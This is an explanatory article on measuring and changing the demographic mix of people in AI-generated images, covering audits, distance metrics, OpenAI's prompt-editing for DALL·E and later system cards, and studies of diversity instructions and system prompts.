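# Changing the demographics of AI-generated content through prompts or through output selection

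## How a generator's demographics are measured and where they can be changed

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other material in response to a written request, called a prompt. Text-to-image models such as OpenAI's GPT Image, Google's Gemini image models and the freely downloadable Stable Diffusion turn a prompt like "a photo of a doctor" into a picture. This prompt does not specify whether the doctor is a man or a woman, young or old, Black or white, so the model fills in these details, partly by chance. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, start each picture from new random noise, so the same prompt produces a different picture every time.

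Image generators seldom show demographic groups in equal proportions. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion and found that between 97% and 100% of the programmers in the images looked male. A company illustrating a careers website, or a researcher building a set of test photographs, may want a different mix, but usually neither can retrain the model. They can instead change the prompt, or generate more pictures than they need and keep a selection. To know whether either method has worked, they need a way to measure the mix before and after.

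### Source rates

If a model is given the same prompt for a doctor thousands of times, the share of male doctors settles near some figure, say 80%. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026) call these long-run proportions source rates in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*. Each source rate is for one attribute, a demographic category such as a perceived gender, an age band, an ethnicity, or a combination like "older Asian woman". The rates for a full set of categories add up to one. They depend on both the prompt and the model, and users normally can't look them up and can only estimate them from a sample of outputs.

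Image generators can produce lopsided demographics even when the prompt specifies none. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial models, in the versions available in late January 2026, with the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each with the word "photorealistic" added. Each prompt was run 400 times on each model. Of the 1,600 people from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, 93.7% looked like women, while 70.6% of the 1,600 from GPT Image 1.5 looked like men. Over 96% of the combined set fell in the category "white", and none of the people in Gemini's images fell in the categories "Black" or "Asian".

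The averages don't show how much the gender split can change with the wording of a prompt. In GPT Image, "a human being" produced 99.2% men, while "someone" produced 72.5% women. Few people writing a prompt would expect those two phrases to give different results. Wording made little difference in Gemini, where women made up at least 86% of the pictures for every phrase.

### What the annotator records

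Calculating these percentages requires an annotator to assign each picture a category. The annotator may be a person, a classifier (a program trained for that one task) or a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in words. Balestri used DeepFace, a face-analysis library, as did Gupta and Brown. Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The annotator records appearance. The people in generated pictures are fictional and "have no inherent gender or ethnicity" (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, *Stable Bias*, 2023), but they have features that viewers read as social markers. Jiang and colleagues accordingly asked their annotator for "perceived race/ethnicity presentation, not true identity".

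A measured source rate therefore also depends on the annotator, and annotators differ considerably. In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten people label 1,000 generated images and then compared several programs with those labels. CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, agreed with the human labels on sex for 87.2% of images, on race for 71.4% and on age for only 37.9%, not much better than guessing among three age bands. InternVL, a general vision-language model, made no errors on sex but got about a quarter of the race labels wrong. Further training on some 195,000 labelled photographs of faces brought its agreement to 98.6% on race and 95.2% on age. Errors as large as CLIP's can make a skew look smaller than it is. If CLIP's mistakes fell equally on men and women, an audit of a generator with source rates of 80% men and 20% women would report roughly 72% and 28%.

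The list of categories is itself a decision. Luo and colleagues code sex as binary, on the ground that nobody can reliably infer a non-binary gender from a picture, and they leave out Hispanic/Latino because it is an ethnicity whose members look very different from one another. Jiang and colleagues keep Hispanic/Latino as one of four groups. Their racial breakdowns are not comparable, even for the same images. A coarse label can also conceal variation: DeepFace put 95.9% of the Gemini pictures in Balestri's audit in the category "white", yet the skin colours that Balestri measured in them ran well into medium tones. (Some of that may be rendered blush and warm make-up, which Balestri noticed mostly on the women.)

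### Distance from a target

Steering a model means moving its source rates towards a target distribution, the proportions that a user or provider has decided the outputs should have. Who should choose the target, and on what grounds, is a separate question, but the choice affects every measurement. In 2023, women made up 87% of registered nurses in the United States. A generator that draws 87% of its nurses as women meets the target if the aim is to mirror that workforce, but misses it by 37 percentage points if the aim is an even split.

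Two measures of "a long way off" recur in this literature. Write $p_i$ for the source rate of attribute $i$ and $q_i$ for its target. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Suppose a generator has source rates of 80% men and 20% women, and the target is 50% each. Each rate differs from its target by 0.3, and the distance is half the sum of these differences, which is also 0.3. This means that 30 of every 100 pictures would have to show a woman instead of a man to meet the target. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

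KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) comes from information theory:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

For the same generator, this is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It measures how fast evidence builds up that the pictures do not follow the target. Ten pictures provide about 1.9 nats, so the odds against a balanced source typically grow by a factor of e^1.9, or about seven.

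KL divergence is asymmetric, so swapping the source and target in the example changes it to 0.22. It becomes infinite if the generator can produce a category whose target share is zero, whereas total variation distance rises only a little. For independent outputs, KL divergence also grows in proportion to their number, so a hundred pictures from the example generator are 19 nats from a hundred balanced ones. Jiang and colleagues therefore usually divide it by the number of outputs returned.

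### How many images an audit needs

Both formulas assume that the source rates are known, but an auditor has only a sample, and small samples can be misleading. Suppose a perfectly balanced generator produces ten pictures. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of men and women, 176 contain seven or more men and another 176 contain seven or more women, so about 34% of the time the set is split 7 to 3 or worse. A small sample can also hide a real imbalance. A generator with source rates of 80% men and 20% women produces six men or fewer in ten pictures about 12% of the time, which makes it look nearly balanced.

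Gupta and Brown generated 100 pictures for each combination of occupation and model, which gave a margin of error of about 9.8 percentage points. Of their 80 combinations, 16 fell within that margin of an even split, and Gupta and Brown treat these cases as only indicative. For example, 45% of the teachers generated by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium looked male. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many pictures. Balestri's audit used 400 pictures per prompt, which gives a margin of at most 4.9 points, and chance cannot explain the gap between its results for "a human being" and "someone".

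Finer comparisons within an audit use fewer pictures than its overall figure. Gupta and Brown also report that the male share varies with the phrasing of the prompt, by a standard deviation of 9.6 points on average in the oldest Stable Diffusion version and 13.3 in the newest. But each phrasing had only 20 pictures per occupation. In samples of that size, the male share would vary by a standard deviation of 11 points even if the generator produced men and women equally often, so much of the apparent effect of phrasing may be noise.

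Another audit, *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), examined 134 pictures from the image generator Midjourney, covering 67 occupations, with no gender specified in the prompts. Men appeared in 82.1% of the pictures when the prompt named the occupation and in 65.7% when it described the role instead, a difference of eleven pictures. If one treats the two sets as independent samples, the true gap could be between about 2 and 31 percentage points. The audit had only one picture per occupation for each prompt style, so the data can support an average across many jobs but provide almost no evidence about any single job.

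Distances computed from a small sample are also biased upwards. Total variation distance cannot be negative, so noise in either direction counts as a departure from the target. Ten pictures from the perfectly balanced generator show an average distance of 0.12 from 50/50. More categories increase the bias. A generator that was exactly uniform over 16 combinations of gender, age and race would still show a distance of about 0.15 in a sample of 100. A reported distance means little until it is compared with the distance a perfect generator would show at the same sample size.

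### Where one can intervene

Someone can change the demographic mix at five places, which differ mainly in how much of the system that person must control.

| Place | What changes | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The pictures and captions behind the model | The data, and the means to train a model on it |
| Weights | The numerical values inside the model | A copy of the weights, and hardware for further training |
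| Generation process | The steps that lead from noise to a picture | A copy of the model whose steps one can alter |
| Prompt | The words that the model receives | Permission to send prompts |
| Outputs | Which finished pictures the user keeps | Permission to send prompts, an annotator, and money for extra pictures |

Changing the training data is expensive and has a mixed record, though it may seem the most thorough remedy. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attempt by Nichol and colleagues to filter a training set, which produced a model that was still biased and was worse at handling unfamiliar requests. A curated data set also builds in one target mix, so a user who wanted a different mix would need another data set and another model.

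Friedrich and colleagues intervene in the generation process instead. At inference, their method pushes the picture towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse, choosing the direction at random with odds set by the user, such as 50/50 or 70/30. Shen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, change the weights by training Stable Diffusion further with a penalty for straying from a chosen distribution. In one test, they steered age towards 75% young and 25% old while also reducing the skew in gender and race. A more recent method, *FairGen* (2025), also steers the generation process, through the internal representation from which the picture emerges. These methods all aim at an explicit target, which suits a user who wants a particular mix, but they also all need access to the model's internals.

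Users of GPT Image or Gemini have no such access. They send a text request through a web page or an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another) and receive a finished picture. The weights and the intermediate steps stay on the provider's computers. Many of the most capable models are available only in this form, as Jiang and colleagues note, so their users can work only with the prompt and the outputs. The provider can make changes at all five places and can also reword a prompt after the user has sent it.

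Openly published weights remove the restriction in principle. Gupta and Brown ran their four Stable Diffusion versions on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. But running a model at scale can take far more hardware, and many people who use open models rent access from a hosting company, which leaves them in much the same position as Gemini users.

### Four kinds of prompt, and output selection

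A neutral prompt does not mention the attribute. "A photo of a doctor" is neutral with respect to gender, age and ethnicity, and the pictures it produces follow the source rates. Auditors use neutral prompts to find out what a model produces by default.

A diversity instruction adds a sentence to the prompt that asks for varied people or states that people vary, without specifying who appears in any one picture. Bansal and colleagues, whose wording Shen and colleagues quote, extended "a photo of a lawyer" with "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender". Such a sentence may well shift the source rates, but it doesn't set target proportions, so the user has to measure the new rates.

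A sampling instruction specifies proportions. For pictures of three people, Jiang and colleagues prompted image models to "first choose exactly one group composition uniformly at random" from a list, and then to depict it. But each request is handled separately, so the model has no record of the pictures it has already produced and cannot make up for a run of men by depicting more women. The proportions can come out right only if the process inside the model behaves like a fair draw on every request.

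With an attribute-specific prompt, the random draw happens outside the model. The user or a script picks a group at random according to the target and names it in the prompt, for example "a young Asian woman working in medicine or healthcare". Friedrich and colleagues also make their random draw outside the model, but they apply the result by other means. If the model always produced the group named in the prompt, the mix of prompts would set the source rates exactly at the target. Any remaining error comes from pictures that do not match their prompts, or from an annotator who assigns a picture to a different group from the one named in its prompt.

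Output selection means generating more outputs than needed, annotating them, and returning a subset chosen to fit the target distribution. A user who wants 25 men and 25 women from the 80/20 generator would need about 125 pictures on average to get 25 women. Selection algorithms differ in how they trade off the number of extra pictures against closeness to the target.

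## DALL·E 2 and the words added to users' prompts

In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL·E 2, a text-to-image model, to a limited group of users, some of whom reported biased pictures. On 18 July OpenAI announced a "new technique" to make its pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. The technique worked "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI did not say what the technique was. Two days later the company began inviting a million people from its waiting list and selling credits for extra pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) describes the technique in nearly the same words, with "CEO" as the example.

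### The twelve-times figure

The July announcement reported one result, from an internal evaluation in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. This figure measures users' impressions. OpenAI did not publish the number of users, the prompts, or the share of users who saw diversity before the change. If the figure compares two percentages, the earlier one was at most 8.3%, since twelve times anything higher would exceed 100%, but the later one could be almost any percentage.

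Viewers can become twelve times as likely to call a generator's images diverse while its output remains far from the target distribution. Suppose viewers see four pictures of people at a time and call a set diverse if at least one shows a woman. If women make up 1% of the people generated, about 4% of sets would qualify. Raising women's share to 15% would increase that to about 48%, twelve times as many. But the total variation distance from an even split between women and men would fall only from 0.49 to 0.35.

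### How users found the added words

Users worked out the method within hours. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that Andy Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" on the day of the announcement. The pictures showed people holding signs with words like "woman", "Africa", "black", "Asian" and "female". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding words for gender or race to some prompts.

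New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) describes similar tests by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. The prompt "a person holding a sign that says" produced an image of a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A request for pixel art of a person with a text sign produced a woman and the word "FEMALE", and a version with a stick figure produced a man captioned "BLACK MALE".

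These prompts stop where the sign's text should begin, so a word added at the end becomes that text. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless the prompt does. Several signs that all carried demographic words were therefore strong evidence that OpenAI was adding those words to prompts. But a few pictures could not show how often OpenAI added words, or in what proportions.

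An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI declined to give the magazine access to run its own tests.

### From prompt to picture

OpenAI's statements and the sign experiments together suggest four steps:

1. Software checks whether the prompt describes a generic person without specifying race or gender. "A photo of a firefighter" qualifies.
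2. The software picks a race and gender at random, outside the image model, with odds set by the weights.
3. It adds the corresponding words to the end of the prompt, which might become "a photo of a firefighter, black female".
4. The image model draws a picture from the longer prompt, as it would if the user had typed those words.

The result is an attribute-specific prompt written by the provider. Later academic methods assign groups to prompts in much the same way.

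The software can fail to recognise a relevant prompt, and the generator can produce a picture that doesn't match the changed prompt. Suppose a generator's pictures show 80% men and 20% women when no words are added, and the software recognises three-quarters of the relevant prompts and picks men and women equally often. Even if every picture matched its prompt, women would make up only 42.5% of the results, because the missed prompts would still produce 20% women. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) reports that 5% of DALL·E 2's pictures for prompts like "male childcare worker" showed women.

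The weights are the least documented part, since OpenAI published neither the racial categories nor the numbers. About three in five people live in Asia, so if the weights literally matched the world's population, most people in the pictures made from edited prompts should look Asian, whatever their occupation and wherever the user lives.

### Whether the mix changed

Offert and Phan write that a user comparing pictures from before and after 18 July would have seen gender and race more equally distributed in the later ones. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) also reports a range of skin tones and of masculine and feminine features in DALL·E's pictures of occupations, and credits OpenAI's safeguards for this. Neither observation comes with before-and-after counts.

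In later studies, the demographics of DALL·E 2's images differed widely from those of the world's population. Lin, Pandit and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes In, Must Come Out*, used DALL·E 2 to generate 12 faces for each of 19 medical specialties. Reviewers classed 162 of the 228 faces (71%) as white and 37 (16%) as Asian. The overall gender split was nearly even, with 119 men and 109 women, but all 12 dermatologists and all 12 obstetricians were women. If the software had picked each face's gender with even odds, a given specialty would come out all female about once in 4,096 tries. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) reports that only 2% of the people in another set of DALL·E 2 occupational portraits were Black.

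It is hard to tell from these results what the added words did, because outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI edited a given prompt. Lin and colleagues do not report when they made their pictures or whether the technique was active. They found no significant difference between the pictures and the real population of medical residents, and suggest that DALL·E 2 mirrors its training data. That conclusion doesn't follow if OpenAI was changing the prompts. Their test was also weak. Women made up 8 of the 12 radiation oncologists in the pictures but only a third of the real residents, and the test did not find this difference significant.

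### Criticisms and a partial defence

The first complaint was about secrecy. OpenAI had announced that a technique existed, but users did not know that it added words to their prompts. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that the lack of transparency makes it hard for the public to judge how much bias a model has inherited.

The signs also revealed a technical fault in adding words to the end of a prompt. An added word can become part of the phrase before it, so a word meant to describe the person appeared on the sign. Placing the word next to "person" would probably have prevented this error, but that requires software that can rewrite a sentence instead of just extending it.

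Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the update "a sticking plaster". In Wachter's view, the real problem lies in the culture that produced the training data, and OpenAI had only made the system seem less biased. That criticism is true of the added words, but retraining the model would not change the culture either.

Offert and Phan take the criticism further, writing that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". They see this as part of a wider shift in which companies treat large image models as complete and try to improve what users type instead. They also argue that the skew is an accurate portrayal of the whiteness that dominates Western visual culture, not a statistical error, and that hidden keywords conceal this just as the product goes on sale. They are right about the timing, but it doesn't establish OpenAI's motive, and they don't compare the model's pictures with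 any sample of Western images. They do concede that the technique exposes the model's default, in which a person is white unless an extra word changes that.

There is still a reasonable case for the method. OpenAI could introduce it without retraining the model, and could change the target demographics by changing how the added words were weighted. The method did not alter prompts that already specified race and gender. If DALL·E 2 could draw a Black woman as a firefighter when asked but seldom did so otherwise, adding the words addressed the problem directly.

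But adding words to prompts addresses only who appears in the picture. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation* reports that DALL·E drew simpler and more worn-down houses for "An African man standing next to a house" than for the same prompt with "American". Adding a word like "African" to a neutral prompt could therefore introduce a stereotype along with the intended person.

### ChatGPT as the prompt writer

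For its next model, OpenAI had a language model add words to users' prompts. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document describing the model's risks and safeguards, explains that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, turns a vague request into a detailed prompt and sends that to the image model. In early trials, the people in the pictures tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI then tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that it would describe more diverse people when a request didn't specify their identity.

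A language model can fit a description into the sentence, which should avoid the errors seen on the signs, but it can also add too much. In one of OpenAI's examples, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of "tiny potato kings". In another, adding "Japanese" to the description of an elderly man in a park changed the background as well as the man. Attributes could also spread between people. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian but didn't specify the violinist's ethnicity, the violinist tended to look Asian too.

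OpenAI scored several versions of the system on how well they rewrote prompts. ChatGPT scored 60.8 with its original instructions and 64.0 with tuned ones. Adding a second language model to revise the prompt again raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. The scores combine accuracy on several tasks and are meaningful only relative to one another, so they don't show how close the system came to a target. OpenAI also measured how often different races and genders appeared in the rewritten prompts, but did not publish the results. It did not say whether ChatGPT chose the race and gender itself or received a random choice from outside, as in 2022.

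Tests of DALL·E 3 have found skews toward men and toward women. In *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2024), 751 of its pictures showed men, 123 showed women, and 142 were unclassified. But in *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, 78.3% of the critical-care physicians it drew for adult medicine were women, compared with 27.3% of the real attending physicians. The studies used different prompts, and whether each used ChatGPT or the API may also have mattered, since OpenAI notes that safeguards can differ between them.

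### What the later system cards disclose

OpenAI's fullest figures on representation date from March 2025, when it built image generation into GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the new generator with DALL·E 3 on prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". The results for pictures of individuals were:

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
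|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts producing more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts producing more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Shannon entropy, gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Shannon entropy, race | 0.13 | 0.36 |

OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times to see whether it produced more than one gender or race. This is an easy test to pass, because 19 men and one woman count as a mixed result. Shannon entropy measures how evenly the pictures spread over the categories, from 0 if all fall into one category to 1 if the split is even. For two categories with shares $p$ and $1-p$, it is

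$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The gender imbalance is more serious than the 79% suggests. A split of 79% to 21% has an entropy of 0.74, but OpenAI reports 0.27, which corresponds to roughly 95% to 5%. OpenAI probably calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results, with many prompts producing almost only men and others almost only women, a pattern that pooling hides. OpenAI's other measure, the share of prompts that produce both genders in 20 pictures, is consistent with this. If every prompt produced men 79% of the time and women 21% of the time, that share would be about 99%. It was only 46%, so more than half of the prompts produced the same gender in all 20 pictures.

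OpenAI acknowledged that the outputs still favoured men, and planned to add more diverse examples to the model's later training, which would change its weights. It named no target distribution, so nobody can calculate how far the generator is from one. In 2022 OpenAI had given the world's population as its reference, but in 2025 it wrote that its data did not imply a single "correct" balance, and that it eventually wanted results suited to each user's location. OpenAI also reported the bias results without saying whether ChatGPT still added demographic details to prompts.

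The addendum includes a test for unwanted diversity, a year after Google's Gemini drew historical figures with implausible ethnicities. For prompts like "the founding fathers", where OpenAI expected no variation, the people in the images matched the expected attributes 97% of the time, up from 92% for DALL·E 3.

OpenAI has disclosed much less since. It launched GPT Image 1.5, one of the two models in Balestri's audit, on 16 December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches new GPT Image 1.5 model optimized for image editing* (2025). When OpenAI refers back to that version in its next system card, it links to a launch post.

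That next card, OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026), has no figures on gender, race or skin tone. The model's "thinking mode" develops a basic prompt into a more elaborate image, but OpenAI does not explain what determines how people look when the prompt doesn't specify it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) gives results for sexual, hateful, violent and political content, among other categories, but again none for demographic representation. OpenAI does not disclose in either card whether it still adds demographic details to prompts, or what mix of people it is aiming for.

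## Sentences that ask a model for diversity

OpenAI added words naming a race and a gender to prompts. A user who doesn't want to choose who appears in each picture can instead add a diversity instruction, such as a sentence stating that anyone can be a doctor. Researchers have tested such sentences since 2022, and more recently have had language models write them. Their results bear on whether the people in the pictures became more varied, and on the separate question of whether their proportions reached a target set beforehand.

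### An early test with control sentences

Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, tested three publicly available generators: minDALL·E, DALL·E-mini and an early version of Stable Diffusion. They took prompts like "a photo of a doctor" for 25 professions and added sentences about gender or skin colour or, as controls, moral statements unrelated to either. CLIP then classed the people in the pictures as men or women.

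For each profession $k$, let $m_k$ be the number of men and $w_k$ the number of women. The diversity score is

$$\frac{\sum_k |m_k - w_k|}{\sum_k (m_k + w_k)}$$

A lower score means more diversity, despite the metric's name. The score is 0 if every profession has equal numbers of men and women, and 1 if each profession shows only one gender. All-male pilots and all-female nurses do not cancel each other out, because the formula takes the difference within each profession before averaging. Half the score is the average total variation distance from an even split.

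| Words added to "a photo of a [profession]" | minDALL·E | DALL·E-mini | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| "if all individuals can be a [profession] irrespective of their gender" | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| "if all genders can be a [profession]" | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| The "irrespective" sentence with "skin color" | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| The "all genders" sentence with "skin color" | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
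| "if honesty is the best policy" | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| "if compassion is the basis of morality" | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that "irrespective of their gender" works much better than "all genders can be", but this holds only for minDALL·E, where the second wording made the skew worse. The two wordings were almost level on DALL·E-mini, and the second did slightly better on Stable Diffusion. They also report that the skin-colour sentences had no significant effect on gender diversity in these CLIP results, although both sentences lowered Stable Diffusion's score by nearly 0.1.

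The control sentences matter most for interpreting the table. Adding any sentence makes a prompt longer and stranger, which may change the pictures regardless of the sentence's meaning, and each batch of pictures also differs by chance. A fall in the score therefore doesn't show that the meaning of the added words caused it. The fair comparison is with a prompt with an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

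On DALL·E-mini, the sentence about compassion lowered the score more than either sentence about gender, so there is no good evidence that meaning mattered for that model. On minDALL·E, "irrespective of their gender" lowered the score by 0.25, but the controls lowered it by 0.06 and 0.14, so perhaps half of the effect came from something other than gender. The evidence that meaning mattered is clearest for Stable Diffusion, where both gender sentences lowered the score and both controls raised it.

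A further experiment suggests that the wording matters. When Bansal and colleagues removed "irrespective of their gender" from the longer sentence, DALL·E-mini went back to its original skew for police officers and for people wearing make-up. They couldn't explain why the phrase worked, and it appeared only once in the training captions they searched.

Human raters also judged some of the pictures, but among professions they judged only doctors and police officers. The skin-colour sentence with "irrespective" lowered the skin-colour score from 1.00 on all three models to 0.71, 0.67 and 0.50. On minDALL·E, however, the honesty sentence lowered it further, to 0.60. The honesty sentence also had the best gender score on Stable Diffusion when rated by humans (0.53), although it had the worst score on that model when scored with CLIP.

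These samples are too small to support firm conclusions. With nine pictures per profession, even a perfectly balanced generator would score 0.27 on average, and with three it would score 0.50. The gender sentence also cut the average number of Stable Diffusion pictures that the raters considered good from 8.5 to 3 per profession. The model sometimes drew several people, and Bansal and colleagues left such pictures out of the score if the raters could not assign them one gender or skin colour. They may therefore have excluded pictures of a male and a female doctor together, which many people would consider a success.

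The strongest result came from adding "from diverse cultures" to prompts for brides, grooms and weddings, which lowered Stable Diffusion's score comparing Western with non-Western scenes from 0.92 to 0.33. With the two control sentences, the scores were 0.82 and 0.92.

Diversity rose in several of these tests, and in a few the controls suggest that the meaning of the sentence caused the increase. Bansal and colleagues set no target for diversity. If the target is an even split, the best gender score in the table, 0.43, falls short of it, since it corresponds to an average split of about 71 to 29. They did not recommend the sentences as a practical remedy, noting that the models may not always respond reliably.

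### Why such a sentence has no stopping point

In some cases, the added sentence reversed the skew. With the gender sentence, Stable Diffusion drew more women than men as police officers, and DALL·E-mini drew men when prompted for a person wearing make-up. Whether this is an error depends on the target gender ratio, which the sentence doesn't specify.

One user might want pictures of nurses to match the American workforce, while another wants an even split between men and women. If both add "irrespective of their gender" to the same prompt for the same model, it will generate men and women at the same rates for both users, so at most one of them can get the intended mix. A more capable model would not solve this problem, because the phrase does not specify which proportions the user wants.

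Several guesses may be reasonable. *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives three possible targets for the prompt "pastor": equal numbers of men and women, the world population's ratio of 50.4 men to 49.6 women, or the 80 to 20 ratio among actual pastors. The first two are practically the same, but the third would require four times as many men as women.

Even if everyone wanted an even split, one sentence would be unlikely to produce it for every occupation. A sentence that always divided the odds of drawing a man by four would bring an occupation with 80% men to 50%, but one with 97% men would still have 89%, and one that was already balanced would fall to 20%. Real sentences have less regular effects. The "all genders" sentence, for example, lowered Stable Diffusion's diversity score by 0.18 and raised minDALL·E's by 0.19.

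A user could keep changing the wording and measuring the results until the mix was right. But that takes a large sample for each wording, and the wording that works may work only for that prompt and that version of the model. A sampling instruction does state the proportions, but it relies on the model's ability to choose at random.

"Diverse" is also ambiguous, since it can describe a set of pictures or the people within each picture. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, found that these two kinds of diversity can conflict. When a method applied one demographic correction to a whole scene, the overall balance across pictures improved, but the people within each picture became more alike. *Debias Anything* (2026) makes the related point that methods that promote only diversity do not ensure that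 each group gets a fair share.

Sometimes a model shouldn't add any variation, because the user has already specified who should appear or because variation would be historically inaccurate. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for diversifying pictures and found that many changed attributes the prompt had specified. Methods that took the context into account, including some that rewrote prompts, did better.

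Naming a group avoids the ambiguity, but the model may not show that group. Shin and colleagues mostly tested this kind of prompt. When they asked for a "monk who is Black", Stable Diffusion showed a Black monk in none of its 50 pictures, DALL·E 3 in 3 of 53, and Adobe Firefly in 26 of 52. Across their 16 base prompts, all three models matched the requested group more closely when the prompt named it before the subject rather than after.

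### Instructions that the user does not see

Many newer image generators use a large language model to process the prompt. The language model also receives a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions for interpreting requests. It turns both texts into an embedding, a set of numbers that guides image generation. Someone who controls the system can therefore add a diversity instruction to the system prompt without changing the user's prompt.

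Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, studied how these hidden instructions affect the people in the pictures. Their benchmark, CompBias, has 1,024 prompts at four levels of complexity:

1. An occupation alone, such as "a botanist".
2. The occupation with one demographic attribute, such as "an Asian botanist".
3. The same with an action, such as listening to music.
4. A long description that a language model wrote from the occupation alone.

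The researchers generated ten pictures per prompt on each of eight models. Four use a language model to process the prompt (SANA 1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2), and four use older text encoders (two versions each of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1). A vision-language model then recorded gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The bias score runs from 0, for equal shares of every category, to 1, and excludes any attribute the user specified.

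Park and colleagues report that models using a language model were more skewed at every level. With InternVL3 as the annotator, the four older designs averaged between 0.81 and 0.84, while SANA and Qwen-Image averaged 0.86 and 0.87. The gap is small and depends on the annotator. When GPT-4o annotated the pictures, one of the older designs, FLUX.1 Kontext, scored 0.89, worse than SANA. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the language model caused the difference.

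More detailed prompts generally produced more skew. Specifying one attribute tended to narrow the others. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. In SANA's pictures, the InternVL3 score for ethnicity rose from 0.77 to 0.88 between the first and second levels. At the fourth level, the language model sometimes added words like "his", "woman" or "late 40s" to a neutral occupation. Because all ten pictures came from the same description, one added word could fix the gender or age of the whole set.

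Removing the system prompt is a better test of its effect, because everything else about the model stays the same. Over the whole benchmark, removing it lowered the average bias score from 0.902 to 0.890 on Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 on SANA. The default system prompts seem to add some skew, but most of the skew remains without them.

Park and colleagues propose a remedy called FairPro. Before each picture, the language model receives the user's prompt along with an instruction to identify the stereotypes that the prompt might trigger. It then writes a new system prompt for that request, which should preserve whatever the user specified and vary the rest. This takes about 1.6 seconds, which adds 5% to Qwen-Image's running time and 23% to SANA's. On the plain occupation prompts, the bias scores were:

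| Intervention | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| General fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewritten user prompt, default system prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Of these, the general fairness instruction is the most like a standard sentence about diversity. The language model wrote it without seeing the user's prompt or considering likely stereotypes, and scores got slightly worse on both models. Changes this small may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped. Rewriting the user's prompt also did little. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, "a doctor" became "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which specifies varied settings but adds nothing about the person's demographics.

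FairPro made the people in the pictures more varied. Over the whole benchmark, Qwen-Image's gender score fell from 0.925 to 0.816 and its ethnicity score from 0.826 to 0.741, while its age score hardly changed. On a standard test of whether pictures contain the requested objects and layouts, both models' scores fell by less than half a percentage point.

These scores are still far from the uniform mix that Park and colleagues used as their reference. Even a perfectly uniform generator would not score 0 with only ten pictures per prompt. It should score about 0.3 if the score is the usual straight-line distance from uniform, scaled to a maximum of 1. On that assumption, Qwen-Image's pictures for a typical prompt went from roughly 95% one gender to roughly 87%.

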